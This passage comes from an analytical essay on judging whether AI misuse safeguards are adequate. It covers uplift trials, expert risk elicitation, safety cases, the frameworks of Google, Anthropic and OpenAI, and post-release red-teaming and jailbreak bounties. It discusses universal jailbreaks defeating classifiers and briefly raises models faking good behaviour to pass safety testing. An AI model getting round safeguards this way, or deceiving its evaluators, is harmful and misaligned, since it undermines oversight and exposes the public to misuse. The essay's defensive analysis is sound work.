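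The example also shows that the smallest uplift worth detecting depends on the risk model. With a baseline of 13 and a limit of 30 above it, an unprotected assistant would exceed the limit if it made success more than 3.3 times as likely (43 ÷ 13). A trial designed to detect a fivefold increase could miss a smaller one that still exceeds the limit.

Trials on this scale take months, and companies release models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using completed trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores and running a new trial only when the prediction is worrying. Hong's results suggest this could be hard. The models in that trial did very well on biology benchmarks, some of which experts wrote in technical language, but many novices struggled to get accurate help from them, and both groups rated YouTube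 as more useful than any single model.

### Asking experts for the rest

No trial can show how many people will attempt an attack next year or how much damage they will do. For common crimes, records give a rough starting point. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses $500 billion as the annual cost of cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion. The FBI figure is lower partly because it counts only losses that victims report, and partly because the larger figure includes spending on defence.

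When records are lacking, analysts ask experts for estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed method so far, developed by the research organisation SaferAI. Its developers split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, break the attack into steps, and first estimate every quantity for attackers without AI. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task. As in other structured elicitation, they give best guesses and ranges before any discussion. They also state how confident they are in each range, and estimate again after the discussion.

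A computer simulation combines the experts' answers. It repeatedly picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values together. The result is a distribution of annual damage, which shows both the experts' central estimate and their uncertainty.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyber-attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In seven of them, the AI available in late 2025 raised the estimated risk. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others mainly from attacks becoming more likely to succeed or more damaging. This is a reason to doubt any model, including Clymer and colleagues', in which AI changes only how long an attempt takes.

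The numbers deserve little confidence. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part each had to supply about 50 estimates. One gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

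For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, where the two methods can be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the estimated increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. In two scenarios, AI appeared to lower the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than those in the baseline, so at least some of the drop came from the method rather than from AI's effect on attackers.

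Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, either because they have got past the safeguards or because they have altered an open-weight model. Their estimates therefore apply to an assistant without safeguards. To find out what its safeguards achieve, a developer would still have to account for how hard they are to evade. The estimates also leave out any response by defenders, who may be using the same AI to fix their software.

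Anterola and colleagues deal with access more simply, by multiplying the harm from a publicly available model by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's service, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. They estimate that exposure to a model able to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network would have to be cut to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies roughly $67 billion of added harm a year with public access. If the baseline cost of cybercrime were $100 billion or $1 trillion instead of $500 billion, the same calculation would give exposure limits of about 7.5% or 0.75%, respectively.

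These figures do little more than illustrate the method, because the researchers chose the exposure factors and most of the other inputs themselves. Their estimate also adds up a year of attacks, while the $1 billion benchmark, taken from a Californian law, applies to a single incident. The estimate is useful because it gives the developer a question to answer, which is whether identity checks and monitoring keep out more than 98% of the misuse that public access would allow.

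Biology proved harder still. Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach there and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

Broader surveys can't fill the gap, because their answers are too general to show whether one company's classifiers are good enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm (something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The experts may believe that, or the categories may overlap, or people may find it hard to give a probability below 10% to something that worries them.

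Researchers can seldom check experts' estimates against what happened, but Hong's trial allowed it. Before the results were known, specialists and forecasters with good track records predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. The real figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The predictions overestimated how easy the work was and, as far as so few successes can show, how much AI would help. Such overestimates make a risk estimate cautious, but experts may not err the same way about newer models or other crimes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the limits of expert elicitation for advanced AI as underexplored.

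### Numbers or a risk matrix?

Many organisations avoid estimates like these by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Assessors place each risk in a cell, and the cell's label, such as "moderate" or "high", determines what managers do about it. A purely verbal matrix is quick to fill in and needs no figure for damage. But two assessors can agree that misuse is "unlikely" when one means a one in ten chance and the other one in ten thousand.

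Defining the labels removes that ambiguity. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose work the SaferAI methodology paper summarises, propose a matrix with ten levels, in which each likelihood label stands for a stated range of odds and severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. To place a risk in one of the likelihood ranges, assessors multiply the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that misuse leads to harm. The ranges span orders of magnitude, so assessors' probability estimates only need to be accurate enough to identify the right one.

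Bands that wide reasonably reflect the uncertainty in the estimates (the uplift in the worked example ranged from 6.3 to 63), but they are too coarse for judging safeguards. If one band covered 10 to 100 units of damage, the assistant would fall into it both without safeguards (73) and with them (21), and the matrix would show no benefit from removing 71% of the uplift. Yet a trivial change from 101 to 99 would move a risk into a lower band. With tenfold bands on both sides of the grid, two risks in the same cell can differ in expected harm by a factor of nearly 100. A matrix also cannot add risks up, so a developer could rate twenty pathways "low" without noticing that together they exceed its limit.

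A matrix seems adequate for deciding which pathways to study first, since that only requires telling large risks from small ones. But a developer that wants to claim its safeguards keep the risk below a limit needs numbers for both the risk and the limit, and companies often lack even a number for the limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, because the policy's capability thresholds contained no probabilities.

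### Is a doubtful number better than none?

An uplift of 21 is based mostly on opinion, although it sounds like a measurement. Errors can also build up when analysts multiply many estimates. If an expert overestimates each of ten factors by 20%, the result is about six times too high. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but experts who share a blind spot tend to err in the same direction. A company that wants to release its assistant could also lower its risk estimate by assuming 10 attempts a year instead of 15, and nobody could prove it wrong.

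The usual argument for writing down numbers is that managers make an estimate either way. If they release a model because they consider misuse "unlikely", they have still judged that the number of attempts, the chance of success and the resulting damage combine to a tolerable risk, but nobody can see which of the three they relied on. Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain risk model is generally more helpful than none, and Murray and colleagues published their figures partly so that other experts could find exactly where they disagree. The argument seems right as far as it goes, because an outsider can challenge an assumption of 10 attempts a year but has little to challenge in the word "unlikely".

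Supporters of numerical estimates also point to older industries. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses experts' judgements to estimate the risks of power plants. US aviation rules, which the SaferAI methodology paper cites, require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The comparison is only partly fair, because aircraft engineers can test components and learn from an enormous number of flights, and component failures, unlike AI misuse, don't involve someone looking for ways round the safeguards.

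Murray and colleagues argue in that paper that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals don't move, the analysts have to revise it, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome. This argument works well for fraud, where there are thousands of cases a year, but it is much weaker for rare disasters. The worked example implies one success every 77 years without the assistant and one every 29 years with the safeguarded one. The chance of a decade with no successes is 88% in the first case and 71% in the second, so observing such a decade would hardly help anyone tell the two cases apart.

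Stating an estimate is better than hiding it, but that doesn't make the estimate good enough to decide a release. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures from their cyber study for decisions at this stage, and Clymer and colleagues urge caution when a safety case depends heavily on the details of the uplift model. The safety case in the example does, because the assistant passes with 14 attempts a year and fails with 15. The developer should report this threshold along with the figure of 21, and explain why it believes there will be fewer attempts.

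Some decisions can be made without relying on the weakest numbers. Anterola and colleagues propose making stronger cyber safeguards mandatory once a model can carry out their chosen simulated network attack from start to finish within a fixed computing budget. They used expected harm to explain why that ability matters, but the trigger is a test result, and they say it would stand even if their dollar estimates changed.

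## When are safeguards judged good enough, and who decides?

The developer in the worked example had set a limit of 30 units of added damage a year, so it could compare its estimate of 21 with the limit and release the assistant. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI instead describe in words the risk they will accept, and each decides for itself whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

### Google's rule

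Google has two kinds of capability threshold for misuse. A Critical Capability Level marks abilities that, without safeguards, could contribute to severe harm. A Tracked Capability Level, which Google introduced in April 2026, marks abilities that could contribute to significant but less than severe harm. Google has set only one Tracked Capability Level for misuse, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When a model reaches either kind of threshold, Google assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and for a Critical Capability Level it also makes a safety case.

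Google lists five things that the assessment could take into account:

- How well the safeguards work. For example, tests of refusals and jailbreaks might together imply that threat actors are unlikely to get past them.
- How likely misuse is and how much damage it would do. Google also asks this about people circumventing or switching off the safeguards, and about the model becoming more capable after the assessment.
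- How widely Google will release the model. A small private release may carry much less risk than a public one.
- What other companies' models offer. If a rival's model has reached the same threshold and has weaker safeguards, Google's release is less likely to add much risk.
- How often people have tried this kind of misuse before, and how badly it turned out. Frequent attempts call for stronger safeguards.

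This is a sensible list, but Google doesn't weight the items or commit to considering all of them. Suppose a red team gets past the safeguards in a day, and a rival already offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. One assessor could reject the release because of the first fact, another could approve it because of the second, and both would have followed the framework.

Google will consider the safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the increase in likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level", which it doesn't define. The rule covers only likelihood, so read literally, it would allow a release that made attacks deadlier but no more common. Google probably doesn't intend this, since its list includes the consequences of misuse.

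Google defines its misuse thresholds by the harm a model could add to a world without generative AI, but when it judges residual risk, it may compare the model with competing models. A model could therefore be dangerous enough to cross a threshold and still pass with modest safeguards, because another developer's model is just as dangerous. Anyone who rejects the marginal risk argument will think this rule too lenient.

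At Google, an internal "governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't say who sits on this body or whether it can overrule an executive who wants to launch. If a model reaches a Critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google aims to share information with the authorities, but it doesn't give them a say in the release. Google's rules for misuse safeguards cover only releases outside the company. For its own employees, it relies on background checks and limits on access.

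### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic used to make stronger commitments about safeguards than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy required the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

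Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic explains that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

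Anthropic recommends a standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. To do so, it would probably need to show that jailbreaks are hard to use reliably and to keep using. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

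Anthropic's own plan for these models is more concrete. The company promises classifiers at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, along with red-teaming, bug bounties and access controls. A tester could check the classifiers' robustness by attacking the old and new ones in the same way. But the standard is only relative, so a new system could match its predecessor and still be too weak. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against an older design of these classifiers.

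The gap between plan and recommendation is wider for novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The recommended standard is that even a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It says it expects to meet the recommended standard for known weapons, but doesn't say this for novel ones.

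Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models and explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify it. It aims to have independent experts review them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes and that the "strong argument" standard is flexible, so the policy depends on trust. The standard is flexible, but a published report at least gives outsiders some reasoning to dispute. Anthropic accepts that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which developers' arguments are adequate.

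OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a firmer promise that OpenAI will not deploy a model that has crossed one of its thresholds until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's announcement of this version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the requirements for meeting that standard as stronger than before. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the directions for misuse safeguards reasonable but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

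OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the definition doesn't include a probability. If safeguards cut the yearly chance of such an event from 1% to 0.1%, nobody could tell from this definition whether they had minimised the risk sufficiently. Fortune (2025) also reported that, as an exception to its promise, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

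| Company | What the evidence has to show | Who judges it | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The release adds no more than an acceptable amount to the likelihood of harm | An internal governance function | No number |
| Anthropic | People will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm (a recommendation to the industry) | Anthropic, which aims to get outside reviews of its Risk Reports | No number |
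| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI, which says it will also show outsiders that they are sufficient | A number for severity, none for probability |

Choosing a number is hard because it means stating how many expected deaths a company will tolerate. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer makes this easier by aiming to reduce the risk from its safeguarded assistant to that of a less capable model without safeguards, one that would fall under a lower risk level in the company's policy. Google already accepts unprotected models just below its lowest threshold, so it could similarly require a safeguarded model to be no riskier than one of those. This would give outsiders a definite claim to examine, but the developer would still have to estimate both risks. If the company had set its threshold too high, the safeguards would also be too weak.

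### The claims in a safety case

The parts of Clymer and colleagues' safety case are easier to judge together. The main claim is that the safeguarded assistant does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above a stated limit. Three claims support it:

1. The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular pathway.
2. As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk through that pathway stays below the limit.
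3. The safeguards will stay in place.

The second claim needs the most support. The developer has to show that its tests give a cautious estimate of the risk a month ahead, that this estimate is below the limit, and that it would correct any problem within the month. Clymer and colleagues break these points down further into eleven claims that they can support directly.

| Claim | What supports it |
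|---|---|
| Only one pathway matters | Experts' reading of dangerous capability evaluations |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | A written policy |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert judgement |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | The design of the test, plus expert judgement of how many answers a novice can use in a day |
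| Red-teamers are at least as capable, well equipped and motivated as novices | Facts about their hiring, pay, resources and access |
| The model behaves in the test as it will in use | Reasoning about deceptive or tampered models |
| The estimate of the time attackers lose to bans is cautious | A separate red-team test, adjusted by experts |
| The uplift model does not understate the current risk | Expert judgement |
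| The forecast does not understate the risk if the safeguards suddenly fail | Expert judgement |
| The estimated risk a month ahead is below the limit | A calculation from red-team results and experts' estimates |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written policies, plus a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

Red-team results directly support only two of these claims, the one about bans and the one about the estimated risk. Expert opinion supports at least part of six claims, including the one about bans, and supplies most of the numbers in the risk calculation. Without red-teaming, the developer would have no idea how long the safeguards delay anyone. But if the experts chose the wrong requests, even thousands of hours of testing would measure resistance to the wrong attack.

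Some of the other support is easier to check than expert opinion. An auditor could read the red-teamers' contracts to see whether their pay rewarded success and whether any of them owned shares in the developer. The claim that the developer will act within a month is much weaker, because only the developer's own policy supports it. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that developers practise their response before release. Drill results would be better evidence than the policy, although they can't show whether managers would withdraw a profitable product.

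Clymer and colleagues' claim about the model's behaviour applies to the models of 2025. They argue that nobody able to tamper with the model's training is likely to want to help novices, and that language models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer using the same template for a more capable model would have to justify the claim again.

### How confident should the developer be?

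A safety case can have a convincing structure and still leave readers unsure how much to believe it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that engineers in older industries commonly assess their confidence in the argument as well as making it. Clymer and colleagues warn that their safety case would be highly uncertain in practice, but they do not state how confident they are in the individual claims.

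Doing so would be hard because the developer would need to know how possible errors in the claims are related, and it is unlikely to have data on that. Suppose it is 95% sure of each of the eleven claims. If its doubts are independent, the chance that all eleven are true is only about 57% (0.95¹¹). If all the doubts have the same cause, such as one expert who might be wrong about everything, the chance could be as high as 95%. In the worst case, where no two claims are ever wrong together, the chance falls to 45%.

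None of these figures is the chance that the assistant is safe. Multiplying the confidence in each claim treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some claims could be slightly wrong without much effect because the developer has made cautious assumptions elsewhere. If the test requests were a little too easy to block, for example, the red team's greater skill might compensate. A mistake about the pathway would be far more serious, since the developer might not have measured the main risk at all.

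The risk estimate also depends on how confident the developer is that its safeguards work. In the worked example, the assistant added 21 units of damage a year with its safeguards and 73 without them. If there were a 10% chance that the safeguards didn't work at all, the expected figure would be about 26 (0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 73), which is within the limit of 30. At about 17%, it would reach the limit. The developer would therefore need to be at least 83% confident in its safeguards to release the assistant, even if every other number were correct. It would have to rely on expert judgement to estimate that confidence too.

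### Objections from safety engineers

Engineers in the UK's nuclear industry have used safety cases since 1965, and many other industries have since adopted them. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the method's name and reputation but little of the method itself. Their criticism covers the whole literature on safety cases for advanced AI, including Goemans and colleagues' template.

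Feakins and colleagues object mainly that AI developers start their safety cases too late. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case during design and maintain it until they take the system out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made a long series of decisions that lowered the chance of failure, and the tests before release are only one part of the case. Feakins and colleagues say that AI developers mostly argue that a system is safe because they tested it at the end and found nothing wrong.

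This objection applies to Clymer and colleagues' example, in which a developer puts safeguards around an assistant that can already help with serious harm. No claim in the table concerns whether the developer could have left dangerous material out of the training data or needed to give the assistant that ability at all. A case that began earlier in development would have to explain those choices.

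Feakins and colleagues also worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic document that confirms a decision someone has already made. They cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who believes that writing safety cases distorts people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a good safety case does gather evidence, because engineers record each hazard and what they did about it as they work. That seems right in principle, but a company rushing to launch could fill in these records carelessly too.

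A more technical complaint comes from Feakins and colleagues, who found an AI safety case that placed evidence directly beneath a claim with no argument connecting the two. The table above has the same problem wherever it lists only "expert judgement". Clymer and colleagues were writing a template, so they had no experts to describe, but a real developer would need to say who the experts were, what they examined and why it convinced them.

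The critics would also change the standard for accepting risk. UK safety law often requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under Clymer and colleagues' rule, the developer in the worked example could stop at 21 because the limit is 30, but the UK principle would require it to keep considering whether a cheap improvement to its classifiers could lower the figure to 15. Google's framework has a weaker version of this idea. It says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation", but it does not tilt the balance towards safety.

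Clymer and colleagues wrote before this critique appeared, but their paper contains a partial reply. They describe a safety case as an ongoing process, not a one-time certification, and the developer they describe keeps testing while the assistant is in use. They also examined only the safeguards around a finished assistant, and a narrow case can be useful as part of a wider one. Feakins and colleagues accept that the AI literature's testing methods are rigorous and could form important parts of a safety evaluation.

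The alternative that Feakins and colleagues propose is also incomplete. In a short example about weapons of mass destruction, they note that developers can't entirely remove dangerous knowledge from a model's training data, and they suggest two kinds of safety training to reduce the remaining risk. The person responsible then decides whether to accept the risk that is left. But they don't estimate how much either kind of training achieves, so the example doesn't help that person decide. They also acknowledge that AI lacks the industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive requirements. Their critique gives good reasons to start a safety case earlier, but a developer would still need something like Clymer and colleagues' measurements at the end.

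Developers may be moving in that direction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) organises the company's precautions by stage. OpenAI contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once its own staff use them, and adds protection against large-scale misuse at release. Covering every stage partly answers the objection, but OpenAI still has to show that the precautions at each stage work.

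### Two decisions in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, each with different safeguards. In the June system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Yet Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Those two statements are compatible. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic sets the threshold at a model that could replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model could save such a team a lot of work without replacing that specialist. But deciding when a great deal of help amounts to replacement is a matter of judgement, and it affects which safeguards Anthropic recommends. Above the threshold, it recommends safeguards that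 would defeat even well-resourced teams, while below it the recommendation for known weapons concerns only individuals and relatively small teams.

Releasing one model in two forms also shows why a developer can't judge safeguards from the model alone. The two forms may have the same underlying abilities, but each needs its own argument about who can use it and what they could get from it. For instance, if a developer gives vetted customers looser classifiers, preventing misuse depends more on the identity checks. A red-team result for the stricter form would provide little evidence about the looser one.

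OpenAI faced a similar decision over GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of this kind while it strengthened its safeguards, and was preparing a new version of the framework.

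On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The company began a wider release two days later, with safeguards that block advanced cyber requests.

Restricting access in this way lowers the number of people who could misuse the full capabilities, so OpenAI has to show that its checks keep the wrong people out of the small group, rather than that those capabilities would be safe in everyone's hands. The public version also depends on safeguards, because a jailbreak might recover some of the abilities that they block. OpenAI made this decision, about its first model at the highest cyber level, only weeks after it began rewriting the rules for such decisions. The rewrite may have been prudent if the old rules were inadequate, but it made it harder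 for outsiders to know which standard the company was applying.

### What can outsiders check?

SaferAI has examined how much the companies' policies let outsiders verify. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the industry could already have made up much of the shortfall.

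The results on misuse safeguards were especially poor:

| What SaferAI looked for | Highest score | Companies with that score |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the safeguards meet the company's own standard | 25% | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Verification of this by a third party | 25% | G42, OpenAI |
| A measurable standard for the safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% | 10% | Not listed |

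The two companies that scored 25% for outside verification both kept it optional. No company promised not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The researchers couldn't tell who had the final say on many important decisions.

These scores measure only companies' written policies, so a company with strong private safeguards and a short policy would score badly, while one that broke its promises could score well. The researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also gave credit for having a process without judging its quality. SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. The scores for Anthropic and Google predate their 2026 policies, but Google's newer framework still has no measurable standard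 for misuse safeguards, so the researchers' criticism on that point remains valid.

A commitment to a success rate below 1% would be useful only if it also stated the requests, the number of tries and the attacker, because the rate depends on all three. For example, a company could promise that testers with a certain level of skill and 40 hours each would get usable answers to no more than a given share of its test requests. An independent tester could then repeat the test to check whether the company had kept its promise.

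Some governments now give these policies legal force. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 Mondaq report.

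Companies have begun to write separate documents for these laws. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code, but it still bases its own decisions on its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also addresses the Californian law's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate compliance document. It uses the term more loosely in its main policy, for harms such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

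The weakness of the Californian approach is that it penalises companies for breaking promises they wrote themselves. SaferAI's researchers point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator could show that a company had exceeded a stated success rate in a stated test, but would find it much harder to prove that a risk was not "acceptable". Companies that worry about fines therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague. The EU's code reduces this problem by setting criteria for what a framework must contain. But GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Legislators therefore started from documents in which no developer had said how much risk was too much.

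## How is the judgement kept up to date after release?

A developer judges its safeguards on the system it tested, against the attacks its testers found in the time they had. A sound judgement can become wrong within months of release, because many more people try to get round the safeguards, the developer keeps changing them, and criminals may find better tools to use with the model.

### Why test results go out of date

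In the first trial of Anthropic's classifiers, testers spent about 4,720 hours trying to jailbreak them. If, hypothetically, 10,000 users of a public assistant each spent an hour a week trying to jailbreak it, they would match that total in less than four days. Most would mean no harm, but Clymer and colleagues point out that they may share what they find. A novice could then use a universal jailbreak that he could never have discovered himself.

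New findings can quickly change how strong a system looks. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests in June and July 2026 found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reported that researchers had found one that got the model to help with cyber-attacks. Both results can be right because the leaderboard used only fixed attacks, but someone who had read only the leaderboard would have overestimated the system's strength.

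Developers also loosen safeguards on purpose. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers it knew were stricter than ideal, and planned to reduce false alarms later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that made the system switch to a weaker model about 85% less often in response to biology questions. The update helped people who wanted to understand a lab result, but red-team results from June apply to the stricter version. Someone has to repeat the tests to find out whether the update also let more harmful requests through. Safeguards can also get weaker by accident, as Franco's tests of Fable 5.1 suggest.

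A model can become more useful to criminals after release, even if it hasn't changed, when someone writes better software for it to work with. Both the dangerous capability evaluation and the test of the safeguards are then out of date. The AI Security Institute adds that parts of a pathway that don't involve AI may get easier. For example, a new payment service that made stolen money harder to recall would make the same scam script more valuable.

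### Test, keep testing, correct

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer deals with these changes by following three policies:

1. Before release, it evaluates the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below its limit.
2. While the assistant is in use, the red team keeps attacking it. Testers can spend months looking for a jailbreak, search the internet for other people's, and buy them on black markets with as much money as a novice would have.
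3. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will pass the limit, the developer corrects the problem within a month. It can strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

The third policy depends on a forecast, so the developer should act before the limit is passed. In the worked example, the assistant added 21 units of damage a year and the limit was 30, so the developer should act if new test results pointed towards 35. The forecast is only as good as the testing under the second policy, which is expensive because the developer has to keep paying skilled attackers after launch.

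OpenAI describes part of such a programme in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. It retested the model with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which shows whether an update has reopened known weaknesses. It also ran new rounds of automated attacks, which may find unknown ones.

### What if the safeguards failed overnight?

Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, then simulated the worst case to check whether that was short enough. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working for everyone.

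The program starts each novice's project at a random time. Until the jailbreak appears, the novice's chance of success grows at the slow rate of the safeguarded assistant. On the day it appears, the program calculates how long the novice would have needed to make the same progress with the unprotected assistant. The chance of success then grows from that point at the unprotected rate. The program repeats this many times to estimate how the annual risk changes.

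Suppose the safeguards double the time a project takes. After 60 days, a novice has got as far as he would have in 30 days without them. If the jailbreak appears that day, 30 days later he will have reached the 60-day point on the unprotected curve, rather than the 45-day point he would have reached with working safeguards. Because he still has work to do after the jailbreak appears, the risk rises gradually and levels off at a higher rate.

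In Clymer and colleagues' example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough even if the developer found no fix and had to restrict access.

The three months depend on the chosen numbers, especially how far below the limit the assistant starts. Suppose the uplift in the worked example rose steadily from 21 to 73 over the year after the jailbreak. It would pass the limit of 30 after about two months. If the developer had released the assistant at 28, it would have only about 16 days to react before the uplift passed the limit.

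The developer also has to find out that the jailbreak exists. If the margin is three months and repairs take one month, the repairs would finish too late if criminals had shared the jailbreak privately for ten weeks before a tester found it.

The simulation assumes that the jailbreak leaves the assistant as dangerous as one with no safeguards. This is cautious, because some jailbreaks make answers worse and account bans may still slow people down. It also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try to misuse the assistant or when they start. That could understate the risk, since news of a working jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

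The argument fails when harm needs only a few requests or a few days. A fraudster who wants three answers could get them within an hour, long before anyone patched the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to make for such threats, and leave them as an open question. Against them, the developer would need safeguards that hold from the first day, or would have to keep the dangerous ability away from the public.

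### Paying outsiders to find jailbreaks

A bounty programme can provide some of the continuous testing that the second policy requires. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved from occasional bounties to permanent ones. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2024, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The current terms are in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and an announcement by OpenAI (2026), whose permanent programme replaced the shorter *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

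| Programme | What wins the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field | $15,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | One prompt that gets answers to ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | One prompt that gets answers to five biological questions without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
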